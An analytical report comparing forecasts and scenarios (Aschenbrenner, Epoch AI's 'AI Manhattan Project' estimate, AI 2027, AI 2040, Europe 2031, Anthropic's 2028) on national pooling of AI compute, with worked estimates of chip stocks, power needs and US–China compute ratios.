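In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by training a new model on an existing one's answers, without breaking into the company that made it. Moving researchers to a guarded site wouldn't prevent this while the public could still use the models. The report recommends sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction and building American open-weight alternatives, all of which would leave American developers separate.

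Nationalisation had some public supporters. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for it because he thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs, a concern that would remain even without a race against China.

By early December 2026, the American AI companies had not merged and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for a government AGI project. Aschenbrenner's forecast can still come true, since he allows until 2028 for the project to start. But he also estimates that the project needs a couple of years to prepare. If work began in January 2027, the merged organisation would be ready around the start of 2029, when he expects AI systems to be rapidly improving AI already.

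## Epoch AI's estimate of an "AI Manhattan Project"

Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project without estimating how much compute it would control. A year later, in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's training run and 500 times as large as the biggest run at the time they wrote.

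Epoch AI's estimate assumes that the project has ample money and political support, but Epoch AI neither predicts nor recommends such a project. It defines the project as one in which the US government takes the initiative, private companies' AI compute comes under government control, and annual spending reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. Epoch AI took the idea seriously partly because of the Commission's recommendation to Congress.

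### From a budget to a training run

The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger sum and assume that the project spends it every year for three years. They expect 80% of the money to buy hardware, and each dollar to buy 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before. At first-year prices, the three years of hardware are therefore worth:

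**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion**

With 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, so the project's chips could perform up to 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. Berg and Ho double this because the chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, then multiply by 0.4 because they expect a training run to achieve 40% of the chips' maximum speed. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

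Epoch AI also estimates how many chips American companies would buy without a national project. It uses Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 and the American share of the world's AI compute to estimate that the United States has about $99 billion of AI hardware. Projecting those sales forward gives average spending of about $230 billion a year and a total of 27 million H100e by the end of 2027.

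Berg and Ho give two sizes for the training run that these chips could complete, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in their main conclusion and 3 × 10²⁹ in their calculations. The smaller figure fits their other assumptions. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. With the same doubling for 8-bit numbers and the same 40% efficiency, 27 million of them would complete 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to run at about 64% of their maximum speed.

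The two methods differ mainly in the chip price they assume. At about $45,000 per H100, the $779 billion budget would buy only about 17 million H100e. Dean uses about $23,000 per H100e for 2025, falling to $15,000 in 2027. At those prices, the same hardware budget would buy about 31 million H100e, slightly more than the projection from Nvidia's sales.

### What pooling adds and what money adds

Extra money contributes almost nothing to this result, despite the comparison with Apollo. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year is in line with what American companies were already likely to spend on Nvidia's hardware. The government would mainly change who controlled the chips and what the chips were used for.

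Berg and Ho estimate that the whole programme would put training runs about two years ahead of schedule. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 (the estimated size of xAI's Grok 3), it would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is roughly 16 times as large, which is two years of growth at that rate, in line with their estimate.

Pooling accounts for about half of that lead. According to Berg and Ho, pooling the country's compute would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much, equivalent to about a year of scaling. This assumes that the project would use the same fraction of its compute for its largest training run as a company would.

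The other factor of three or four must come from using a larger fraction of the chips, since the calculation puts every chip to work on one training run for 100 days, which companies don't do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

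A national project could set all that work aside for 100 days, but it would be giving up customers and experiments in exchange for the second year of progress. That would be a poor trade during a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, where a shortage of compute for experiments limits research.

Extra investment would add less than pooling. If the government spent $244 billion a year on top of the companies' $230 billion, and manufacturers could meet the demand at the same prices, the country would buy about twice as many chips. If a project's compute grows fourfold a year, doubling it saves six months. To match pooling, the government would have to pay for more than three times as many chips as the companies were already buying.

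### Why *AI 2027* has a smaller gain and more chips

The merger in *AI 2027* multiplies OpenBrain's compute by only 2.5, but the merged project has nearly twice as many chips as Berg and Ho expect.

| | Berg and Ho | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| American compute, end of 2027 | 27 million H100e | 70 million H100e |
| Leading project's share of it before pooling | 20–25% (implied) | 29% |
| Share of it that the project pools | 100% | 71% |
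| Project's compute after pooling | 27 million H100e | 50 million H100e |
| Gain from pooling | 4–5 times | 2.5 times |

The gain is smaller in *AI 2027* for two reasons. OpenBrain starts with 29% of American compute, so taking over all the rest would increase its compute only 3.5-fold. Unlike Berg and Ho, *AI 2027* also excludes chips that would be hard to integrate, which lowers the gain to 2.5-fold.

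OpenBrain starts with a larger share partly because the merger in *AI 2027* happens in late 2027, after the company has spent three years growing faster than the industry. A gain of four to five times better fits 2025, when no developer had such a large share.

The larger number of chips comes from a more optimistic forecast of the national stock. Berg and Ho count only Nvidia's hardware, but they note that Google's chips made up about 25% of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Adding Google's chips in that proportion would raise the total from 27 million H100e to about 36 million. The rest of the difference comes mostly from higher assumed spending. Dean expects manufacturers to make 60 million H100e in 2027, which would cost about $900 billion at $15,000 each. An American share of 70% would cost $630 billion in one year, nearly three times Berg and Ho's annual average.

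### Spending and chip stocks in 2026

Private spending has since passed the Apollo benchmark. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditures of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of that pays for things other than AI, but the total is about three times the budget of the hypothetical national project and about 2.4% of the GDP that Berg and Ho's percentages imply. In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent more than $210 billion.

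More money would also buy less than it would have in 2025. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Epoch AI found that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026. Berg and Ho had warned that demand from a national project could push up prices, and such a project would now be bidding in a market that is already short of supply.

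Public money might matter more if private spending fell. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the four companies' capital expenditures have nearly tripled in two years and that investors want to know when they will see returns. If the companies cut back, a government could keep the chip factories busy, as it does with weapons makers in peacetime.

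The stock of chips is also growing faster than Berg and Ho expected. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with 2.25-fold in Dean's forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to sites in the United States.

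Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 13 million in that year alone. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach roughly 53 million by the end of 2026 and 137 million by the end of 2027. If installation takes three months, about 30 million H100e would be running in the United States by the end of 2026. That is more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected by the end of 2027, and no government programme would be needed to buy them.

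Growth may not continue at that rate. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of a slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e for the end of 2027 would be right only if growth became much slower, and even then Berg and Ho's 27 million would be far too low.

One company may soon have as much compute as Berg and Ho estimated for the whole country. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 28 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI itself expects its data centres to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which implies somewhat less compute. If the number is 12, and its hardware keeps becoming more efficient at the recent pace, OpenAI would have about 20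 million H100e.

### The shrinking gain from pooling

At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together used computing power equivalent to 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Pooling it would have given the new project 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had. A government could gain more by also taking chips from cloud customers and from Google's and Meta's other businesses.

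The next table extends the comparison to the whole national stock, meaning the chips running inside the United States. It assumes that OpenAI remains the largest developer. The last column excludes two sevenths of the stock, the proportion that *AI 2027* considers hard to integrate. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are projected from the growth rates above.

| End of year | OpenAI's compute | Chips running in the US | Gain from pooling all of them | Gain from pooling five sevenths |
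|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.7 million H100e | 11.5 million H100e | 6.6 times | 4.7 times |
| 2026 | 7 million | 30 million | 4.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 2027 | 20–28 million | 78 million | 2.8–3.9 times | 2.0–2.8 times |

After a deduction for hard-to-integrate chips, the gain from pooling is 4.7 times in 2025, in line with Berg and Ho, and 2.0 to 2.8 times in 2027, in line with *AI 2027*. Both estimates can therefore be about right for their dates. Pooling adds less each year because the leading company's share of the country's compute is growing without government help.

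A government that pools compute only after AI has begun to automate research therefore gets a larger project than it would have two years earlier, but a smaller advantage over what the leading company could do alone. Neither source discusses this drawback of waiting.

Companies are also moving compute between themselves. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Such deals shift compute to the developers with the most demand for it, while leaving the companies independent. They also raise the largest developers' shares of total compute, so a later merger could add less.

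### Power, war and experiments that take time

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e at a single site would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average electricity use. They conclude that power wouldn't stop the project. Developers already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize equipment orders.

The 7.4 GW estimate is probably too low. It implies 0.27 kW per H100e, while Dean expects 0.62 kW for the world's average chip at the end of 2027. Berg and Ho list a 40% utilisation rate among the assumptions behind their power figure, but a chip that achieves 40% of its maximum arithmetic rate still draws most of its full power, because it spends much of the remaining time moving data. Without that assumption, the total would be 18.5 GW. At Dean's figure, the site would need about 17 GW, nearly twice the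 planned gas capacity.

Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case for the electricity supply. Power would be much less of a constraint if the government pooled chips where they are, since those sites already have a supply and the project wouldn't need a new power station the size of several nuclear plants.

A war over Taiwan would be more damaging. It might prompt the government to start the project, but it would interrupt the supply of new Nvidia chips. Extra money would then buy little additional compute, and most of the project's compute would have to come from chips already installed. Pooling those chips would become more valuable, although the project would be much smaller than Berg and Ho calculate.

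Their third caveat is that some work has to happen in sequence. Before a developer risks a very large training run, it tests its methods in a series of smaller ones, and each test may depend on the results of the last. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more human effort than expected. Many things could fail in a run 500 times as large as any before it. A pooled project could run more tests at once, but it couldn't shorten a test that has to run for a month.

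### Would a merged project go faster?

Berg and Ho say that a unified national project could "very substantially accelerate AI progress". Their calculation supports this for the size of training runs, but they assume that the merged organisation would use its chips as effectively as the separate companies did.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions that assumption in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It accepts that combining compute would speed up American development, but argues that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and that having fewer projects might reduce innovation. It considers the net effect on speed unclear.

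A participant in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* went further, arguing that centralisation would "massively slow down" progress. Another asked whether the same had been true of the American nuclear programme. The first replied that the Manhattan Project was a poor comparison because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it began, whereas a centralised AI project would replace several that were already succeeding.

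The participant suggested nuclear fusion as a better comparison. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs and learning quickly. Supporters of one design, the tokamak, which confines hot gas with magnets, then won most of the government funding by arguing for a few very large machines, and progress slowed. Another participant disputed the cause, arguing that fusion needed better magnets, materials and electronics, and that funding became centralised because the problem was hard. A third replied that companies are now testing designs from the 1960s, and that researchers could have tried some of the newer materials decades earlier.

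Fusion research is no basis for estimating how much a merger would slow AI, but it suggests that a central project does most harm when its managers back one approach and stop funding the others. A merged AI developer could avoid some of this harm by giving several competing teams their own compute, though that would leave less for any single training run.

The table shows how badly run a merged project would have to be before it fell behind the leading company it replaced. The answer depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute, so the table uses three illustrative relationships. None of them is an estimate from these sources.

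| If research speed rises with | Loss of efficiency that cancels a 2.5-fold gain in compute | Loss that cancels a 4.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| compute, in direct proportion | 60% | 78% |
| the square root of compute | 37% | 53% |
| the fourth root of compute | 20% | 31% |

When human researchers and their ideas are the main constraint, extra chips help less and the bottom row is more accurate. A loss of 20% or 30% is easy to imagine if a merger drives away good staff or adds layers of approval. During a takeoff, compute is the scarce input, so the upper rows apply and a merger could be quite inefficient and still produce a net gain.

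That favours merging late, but the gain from pooling shrinks over time, and a late merger would cause disruption when each lost month mattered most. Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years to build a working merged organisation, twice as long as the lead Berg and Ho expect from pooling. The companies could keep working during the changeover, but they would have less reason to invest in projects they were about to hand over.

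### Security and China's response

The merged project's lead over China depends on security as well as speed, because a theft could suddenly wipe out an advantage in compute. Forethought expects one project to be better protected than several, since it would have more resources and closer government support. But it would also be a more attractive target, and attacks might begin earlier, before its defences were ready. If the project were much larger than the companies it replaced, it could also have more weak points, such as staff and buildings.

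One reply in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* uses invented numbers to argue that separate projects are still riskier than a single one. In its example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model, but only a 33% chance against each of three projects because it has to divide its effort. Its chance of stealing at least one of the three models is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and the models are equally valuable.

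Another participant defended the original analysis, arguing that security only has to be good enough and that the government could probably protect two to five projects against other states. If so, merging them would add little security. *AI 2027* gives some support to the opposing view, because in the scenario China steals OpenBrain's model while the company still relies mainly on its own security.

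Forethought also warns that an American merger might prompt China to centralise, perhaps faster and more efficiently, or to disrupt American development by blockading Taiwan. Even if China then pooled the same fraction of its compute, the United States would gain, provided its compute had been more divided than China's.

In *AI 2027* most of that response has already happened, because China pools its compute first. An American merger therefore can't provoke China into pooling, and the United States gets nearly the full benefit. If neither country had pooled its compute, as in December 2026, an American government would have to expect to lose some of its gain once China did the same.

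## Later scenarios and what they assume about pooling

In Epoch AI's estimate and in one ending of *AI 2027*, the American government takes charge of private companies' chips. In most of the scenarios below, all published after *AI 2027*, companies stay in charge of the chips, and governments attract compute, inspect it or keep it from a rival.

*Europe 2031* compares Europe's current path with a much larger building programme. Its compute forecast builds on the one behind *AI 2027*. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures, including one called "Big AI". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a deal between the United States and China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts two outcomes of the competition between those countries.

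| Scenario | Who directs the compute | What governments do | How the US and China compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031, building programme | American companies and several European projects | Attract and build data centres | US about 60% of world compute and China about 13.5%, by power |
| *Advanced AI*, "Big AI" | A few American companies | Restrict chip exports and open models | China can't match American AI |
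| *AI 2040* | Existing companies | Track chips and limit capabilities | Same limit for both |
| *2028*, first scenario | A few American companies lead | Tighten export controls | US 12–24 months ahead |
| *2028*, second scenario | Companies in both countries | Leave loopholes open | China a few months behind |

### Europe 2031: more compute in Europe

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute today, according to Europe 2031. On current policies, its share would rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to just over 5% in 2031, when it would have almost 21 GW of AI data centres. The epilogue hints at a future in which Europe aims for 15% instead, or about 56 GW of the 373 GW expected worldwide.

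The compute forecast assumes that Europe decides in 2026 to host more compute, but it doesn't specify a crisis or breakthrough that prompts the decision. Large data centres take years to build, so most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031. Pooling can be much faster because the chips already exist. If Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 timelines are right, the new European sites would open several years after AI could replace human AI researchers.

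The programme would increase Europe's computing power without pooling it. Europe would attract more investment from American AI companies and use its position in the chip supply chain to obtain American-made chips for "sovereign compute projects". The American companies would presumably run their own sites. Europe would build the data centres as a joint effort, in regions with suitable power and grid connections, but the forecast describes no single developer that would use them all.

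Europe 2031's main goal doesn't require pooling compute. It argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent's access to AI if the continent has a meaningful share of the world's compute. A government can have that leverage over a foreign company's data centre without training any models there.

To train a leading European model, governments could pool two thirds of Europe's compute after the building programme. Their project would then have 10% of the world's total, the same share as DeepCent has in late 2027 in the scenario. But the governments would probably have to take chips that American companies had installed, and those companies would be less willing to invest if they expected this. Without the building programme, pooling would give a European project at most 5.6% of the world's compute. France alone would have about as much after the programme if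 it kept the 37% of European compute that Europe 2031 projects for it.

These shares aren't directly comparable, because Europe's is based on where the chips are and China's on who owns them. Europe's share comes from a list of data centres in Europe, so it includes an American company's site in France.

The programme hardly changes the balance between the United States and China. Chip factories are already close to full capacity, so Europe's gain has to come from other regions. Europe 2031 expects the American share of compute to fall by about 9 percentage points, from just under 70% to about 60%, and China's to fall from 15% to 13.5%. The United States would still have about four and a half times as much compute as China. Part of the American loss would be chips in Europe that American companies own and could still use.

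### *Advanced AI*: concentration without a government project

Daan Juijn, who co-wrote Europe 2031, also worked on *Advanced AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published in July 2025. Its scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated AI development is. Özcan and colleagues write that these dimensions "are not precisely defined", so a scenario's position on them can't be converted into a pooled share of computing power. Two of the scenarios still show how concentration can fall or rise without a government taking over any chips.

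In The Plateau, AI developers run out of high-quality data, and extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns. Investors stop funding huge data centres by late 2026. Smaller models get better at running on phones and laptops, and local groups adapt them to their own languages and needs. American and Chinese officials conclude that AI won't give either side a decisive military edge, which removes the main reason for pooling compute in *AI 2027*.

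Early in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI shares crash. In the other, it succeeds, but competitors hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and within four months another company has a similar model whose weights anyone can download. Criminals use altered versions for a wave of hacking. Governments respond by banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The ban restricts who can obtain a model but lets companies keep their chips.

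The large technology companies kept increasing their spending in 2026, contrary to The Plateau's premise that investment dries up that year. The scenario's point about motives still holds, because a government that doubts AI's military importance has little reason to take chips away from other users.

In Big AI, compute largely determines who has the best AI. A few American companies use their control of chips, cloud services, data and distribution to keep newcomers out, and export restrictions prevent China from catching up. Deepfake crises in 2027 push the United States towards restricting open models, which strengthens the same companies. The concentration comes from the market, with some help from regulation.

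A few companies can control most of a country's compute even if each has far less than a pooled national project would. Suppose American companies have 60% of the world's compute. If three of them have 18% each, they control nine tenths of the American total, but pooling all of it would make the largest project 3.3 times as big. If one company had 40%, pooling would make the largest project only 1.5 times as big. A scenario therefore has to give the largest developer's share, as well as the number of important companies, for readers to work out how much pooling would add.

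In Silicon Blackmail, one ending of Big AI, a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. In *AI 2027*, the President can still bring five companies into a merger in November 2027. A government that waits for the market to concentrate would have fewer companies to persuade, but each might be harder to compel.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* summarises the other three scenarios as centred on competition between the United States and China, international cooperation, and AI systems that automate their own improvement. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also treats the concentration of frontier development as a critical uncertainty. Its scenarios exclude new British policy, including any decision to pool compute, so that officials can use them to test policies.

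### *AI 2040*: inspected data centres and separate companies

*AI 2040* shares four authors with *AI 2027*, and the fifth *AI 2027* author, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the writing. In the story, the deal lets the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a series of alarming AI advances in the late 2020s convinces American leaders that they can't control the situation while racing China. The President proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it also fears losing control and partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

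The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, and each side can send inspectors to the other's sites. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling their own models, up to a limit on capabilities that rises at the same rate in both countries.

The plan in *AI 2040* involves some physical concentration of chips without pooling. Governments decide where chips may be and how capable the resulting AI may become, but each company still directs its own work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control giant armies of AI geniuses. He wants other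 companies and countries to be able to catch up with the leaders. *AI 2027* shows governments pooling compute as a plausible outcome, and *AI 2040* makes clear that this is not a recommendation.

A secret project could still break the deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If China had 15% of the world's compute and pooled a hidden 1.5% of its share, the secret project would have about 0.2% of the world total and would still be far behind the projects in the open.

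A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan considers many possibilities but not a simple American takeover of the AI companies. The reader cited the Defense Production Act and public dislike of the industry, and doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The plan does give governments much of the control a takeover would provide, since they can inspect the data centres and cap what companies build. But it assumes they won't go further, although a complete register of chips and a set of licensed sites would make pooling much easier.

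In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh recommends starting such a register in the United States, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act's powers to collect information. Marsh is much more wary of a law explicitly letting the federal government consolidate compute to increase the US lead over China. Such a law could make China more interested in a deal, because racing would look less promising, but it could also make the United States less interested in one and increase the risk of escalation.

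Marsh also considers scenarios without an international agreement. In one, the American government builds a lead of at least a year over China and uses it for safety research. In another, companies with some concern for safety gather as much compute as they can for the same purpose, with little government involvement. Marsh thinks company-led development is the most likely course, whether or not the leading company cares about safety. Compute could then become concentrated in one company without any official trigger.

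Rules on how companies use their chips could have a larger effect than a merger. Rodriguez and Cox include among their smaller steps a requirement that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. Dean expects the leading company to use only 13% for customers by late 2027. If the other 87% went to research and development in the broad sense, the rule would cut compute for that work by a factor of 4.4. The merger in *AI 2027* multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, so a merged OpenBrain under the rule would have less compute for research and development than an unmerged OpenBrain without the rule.

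If the agreement collapsed, the world would by then have many more chips, and a new race could go faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants the two countries to respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres built during the deal. That would also limit how much compute either government could suddenly pool.

### A war that makes pooling the only way to grow

A forum post from April 2025, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, keeps most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but changes the politics. Its author doesn't consider it the most likely future. A trade war and a depression slow the growth of American compute, and China, which depends on old and smuggled chips, invades Taiwan in late 2026. Engineers at TSMC destroy their own factory before the Chinese can take it. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build, so until then each country must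 rely mostly on the chips it already has.

China then pools its available resources to overtake the United States, while the American president, facing a chip shortage and public anger about AI, limits the percentage of its chips that OpenBrain can use for itself. The post gives no compute shares, but *AI 2027*'s figures indicate how much such an order could matter. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10%. If OpenBrain could use only half of its compute, China would close the gap without adding any chips.

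China gains a slight lead in early 2027, helped by stolen American research, but no takeoff follows. Copies of DeepCent's best model reason too similarly, so thousands of them do only the work of about ten very fast researchers and speed up research threefold. The stock of chips has also stopped growing. In this scenario, pooling puts China ahead but can't sustain progress.

### What a comparison of national totals leaves out

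Anthropic's two scenarios depend on how much compute each country has, and American policy on chips and models decides between them. In the first, the United States closes loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models' capabilities. By 2028 American models are 12–24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese companies keep using smuggled chips, overseas data centres and the output of American models, and they are only a few months behind. Neither scenario has a government bring its country's compute under one project.

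Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose access it wants to restrict. In its paper, it cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It argues that such an advantage compounds, because more compute lets AI companies run more experiments and find better algorithms. But each company runs its own experiments, so a national total is a better guide to how many experiments a country could run if its companies shared their chips and results than to how many any one company can run.

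AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends *AI 2027*'s forecast that China stays a few months behind. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of five to one, and expects little change through 2027. Google had about 15%, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the forecast, China puts two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into one project, while the leading American project reaches 15–20%. The American project is then only 1.5 to 2 times as large as the Chinese one, although the national ratio is still five to one.

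The post calls these assumptions conservative because China centralises "almost all" of its compute while the United States barely centralises. But 10 of China's 15 points is only two thirds. If China pooled all 15, its project could be as large as the leading American one.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's figures. The table assumes a country's largest project has 25% of national compute without pooling and 75% with it. These fractions are illustrative, and the two national ratios come from different estimates.

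| Which country pools | Ratio between projects if the US has 5 times China's compute | If it has 11 times |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 11 |
| China only | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Both | 5 | 11 |
| US only | 15 | 33 |

Suppose stricter export controls raised the ratio of total American to Chinese compute from 5 to 11. If China then pooled its compute and the United States didn't, the leading American project would be 3.7 times as large as China's. That is a smaller advantage than it would have had under the weaker controls if neither country pooled. For any given pooling decisions, the stricter controls would still more than double American compute relative to China's. But a forecast of a 12–24 month lead also needs an assumption about whether China would respond to a growing disadvantage by pooling its compute.

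That response would have a drawback elsewhere in the competition. Anthropic also compares how widely each country uses AI in its economy and sells it abroad. The national total of computing power is a good measure for those comparisons, because many companies can serve customers at once. In Anthropic's second scenario, much of China's strength comes from rapid adoption at home and cheap services overseas, and a pooled project would take chips away from both.

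Whether pooling is worthwhile depends partly on how long the race lasts. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the assumption that the next two years will decide the outcome. It notes that in January 2025, when he wrote a similar essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. If the decisive period keeps moving later, a country that pools early will deprive its other industries of compute for years, and the supply of new chips will matter more than how it divides the old ones.

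National comparisons can also overstate how much time a leading company has. Anthropic argues that close competition with China would push companies to release models without enough safety work. Close competition between American companies could have the same effect, even with China two years behind. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from January 2026, China's DeepCent is more than six months behind before it steals an American model, but the leading American company is only about a month ahead of its American rivals. If that company paused for two months to make its AI safer, it would still be ahead of China but could fall behind those rivals.

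## How triggers and pooled shares set the projected US–China gap

The scenarios give governments different reasons to pool compute, and the reason largely decides which country pools first.

| Case | Trigger | Date | Pooled share | Resulting project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, China | Party leaders conclude that China is falling behind | From mid-2026 | Almost 50% of China's compute, rising to 75% or more | About 10% of world compute |
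| *AI 2027*, United States, slowdown ending | OpenBrain gives up its lead to make its AI safer | November 2027 | 71% of American compute | 50% of world compute |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Agreement that AGI is near, alarming demonstrations, Chinese spying | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not stated | Government-led effort with a trillion-dollar cluster |
| Berg and Ho's national project | None, since they assume political support | By the end of 2027 | 100% of American compute | 27 million H100e |
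| *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China | A war over Taiwan cuts off new chips | Early 2027 | Not stated | A slight lead over the United States |

The table omits *AI 2040* and Anthropic's *2028*, which leave compute with separate companies.

In *AI 2027*, governments pool compute when they fear losing. China does so in mid-2026, when it is six months behind and short of chips, so its leaders risk little by disrupting their companies. The American President merges his country's companies about 16 months later, and only in the ending where OpenBrain gives up its lead.

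This kind of trigger narrows the gap between the countries, because the country with less compute pools it first. In August 2027, American companies outside OpenBrain have half of the world's compute, five times as much as all of China has, and none of it speeds up OpenBrain's research.

Aschenbrenner's triggers would probably have a different effect, because they would alarm Washington and Beijing at about the same time. If both governments then pooled similar fractions of their countries' computing power, the ratio between their projects would stay close to the ratio between the national totals.

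In *AI 2027*, the President arranges the merger only when the American lead is disappearing, so the largest American project coincides with the smallest American lead. This doesn't show that merging does little for a lead.

### Compute ratios under different assumptions

In AI 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's compute in August 2027 and China has 10%, a ratio of 7 to 1. OpenBrain, the largest American project, has 20% and DeepCent, the Chinese project, has nearly 10%, so the ratio between the projects is only about 2 to 1. The two ratios differ entirely because of pooling, since China puts almost all its compute into DeepCent while OpenBrain has 29% of the American total. The November merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50% and the ratio between the projects to 5 to 1.

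The next table varies the Chinese assumptions and keeps OpenBrain's shares fixed. These are calculations from the story's figures and don't appear in *AI 2027*.

| Assumption about China | Largest Chinese project's share of world compute | Ratio before the US merger | Ratio after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of world compute, all pooled, as in the story | 10% | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 10%, with three quarters pooled | 7.5% | 2.7 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
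| 10%, not pooled | 3.3% | 6 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 5%, all pooled | 5% | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 5%, not pooled | 1.7% | 12 to 1 | 30 to 1 |

The rows without pooling assume that China's largest developer has a third of the country's compute, a slightly larger share than OpenBrain has of American compute. These rows are the closest to the situation in December 2026. The 5% figure is roughly China's share measured by ownership, which leaves out rented chips.

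Pooling triples the compute of China's largest project, and the merger multiplies that of America's by 2.5, so the ratio between them changes little. OpenBrain would have six times as much compute as its largest Chinese rival if neither country pooled, and five times as much if both did.

An earlier merger would produce the same 5-to-1 ratio sooner. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute in February 2027, and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's. The national ratio is therefore already about 7 to 1. If the government had merged the same five sevenths of American compute in February, OpenBrain would have had its fivefold advantage nine months sooner, before most of the takeoff.

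### Chips that are hard to combine

These ratios include every pooled chip at its full H100e value. That value already reflects a weak chip's lower processing power, so a further discount for weakness would count it twice. But it doesn't reflect the difficulty of making many kinds of chips work together.

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's non-Nvidia chips can't use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and the company's training code is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. The stolen Agent-2 later helps to fix this.

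For a fair test, the table discounts the chips that each project takes from other companies and leaves its original chips at full value. It again assumes that DeepCent started with a third of China's compute.

| Usefulness of chips taken from other companies | Ratio before the US merger | Ratio after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 75% | 2.4 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
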